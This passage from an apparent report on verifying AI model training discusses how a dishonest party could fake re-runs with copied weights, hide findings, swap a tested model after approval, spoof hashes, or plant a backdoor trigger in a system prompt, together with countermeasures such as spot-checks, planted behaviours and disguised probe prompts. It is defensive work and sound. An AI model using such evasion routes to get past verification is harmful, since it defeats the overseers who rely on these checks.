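Each team should use AI assistants from a different developer and have them review the other team's code. People should also read the code that filters data, assigns rewards or saves weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that a filter ought to catch, which takes little effort and can show whether somebody has disabled it. These measures should catch crude interference but are less reliable against a subtle flaw, and assistants from different developers may have learned from some of the same poisoned web pages.

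### A dishonest second party

The second party could also produce false agreement. It might copy the original model's weights, train them a little further and present the result as a re-run, either to save money or to protect the first party. Or it might find a real difference and not report it.

An undisguised copy would probably be much closer to the original than reference runs are to one another, and that closeness would be a reason to investigate. The second party could disguise the copy with further training, but would then struggle to produce a convincing series of checkpoints from the base model to its result. Spot-checks by a third member, like those in the previous section, would probably catch a largely fabricated series, though researchers have tested such checks only on small models.

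Concealed results are easier to detect. The second party has already sealed its models and test plan, so another member can repeat the comparison for a small fraction of the cost of training. A third member could also add a model with a harmless planted behaviour, without telling the second party which model it is, and check whether the second party reports the behaviour. Comparing the two parties' models won't help if the parties are colluding, so a member with opposing interests should do at least some of this work.

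### A model swapped after the test

Even a perfect check applies only to the file that the partners tested, and somebody could replace that file on the servers the next day. In a rough research note from January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies did not yet reliably prevent such swaps.

Hashes are the right tool for this, and their mathematics is very reliable. The weak point is confirming that the servers are running the file with the approved hash. If the operator's own software calculates the hash, an insider who controls that software can make it report the expected value. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, and approval by several people before any model is deployed. Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its hash, so the partners need to test and seal the compressed version too.

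An insider could change more than the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) could contain a backdoor's trigger. The weights would still match their hash, but the backdoor would be active for every user. The seal should therefore also cover the system prompt and the software that runs the model.

Members can also test the service from outside by sending it prompts and comparing its next-word probabilities with those of the sealed copy. Chauvin and colleagues' method is far too sensitive for comparing separate training runs, but it works well here because the two models should be identical. The test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, since an operator who recognised them could send them to the approved model and send everyone else's prompts to a different one.
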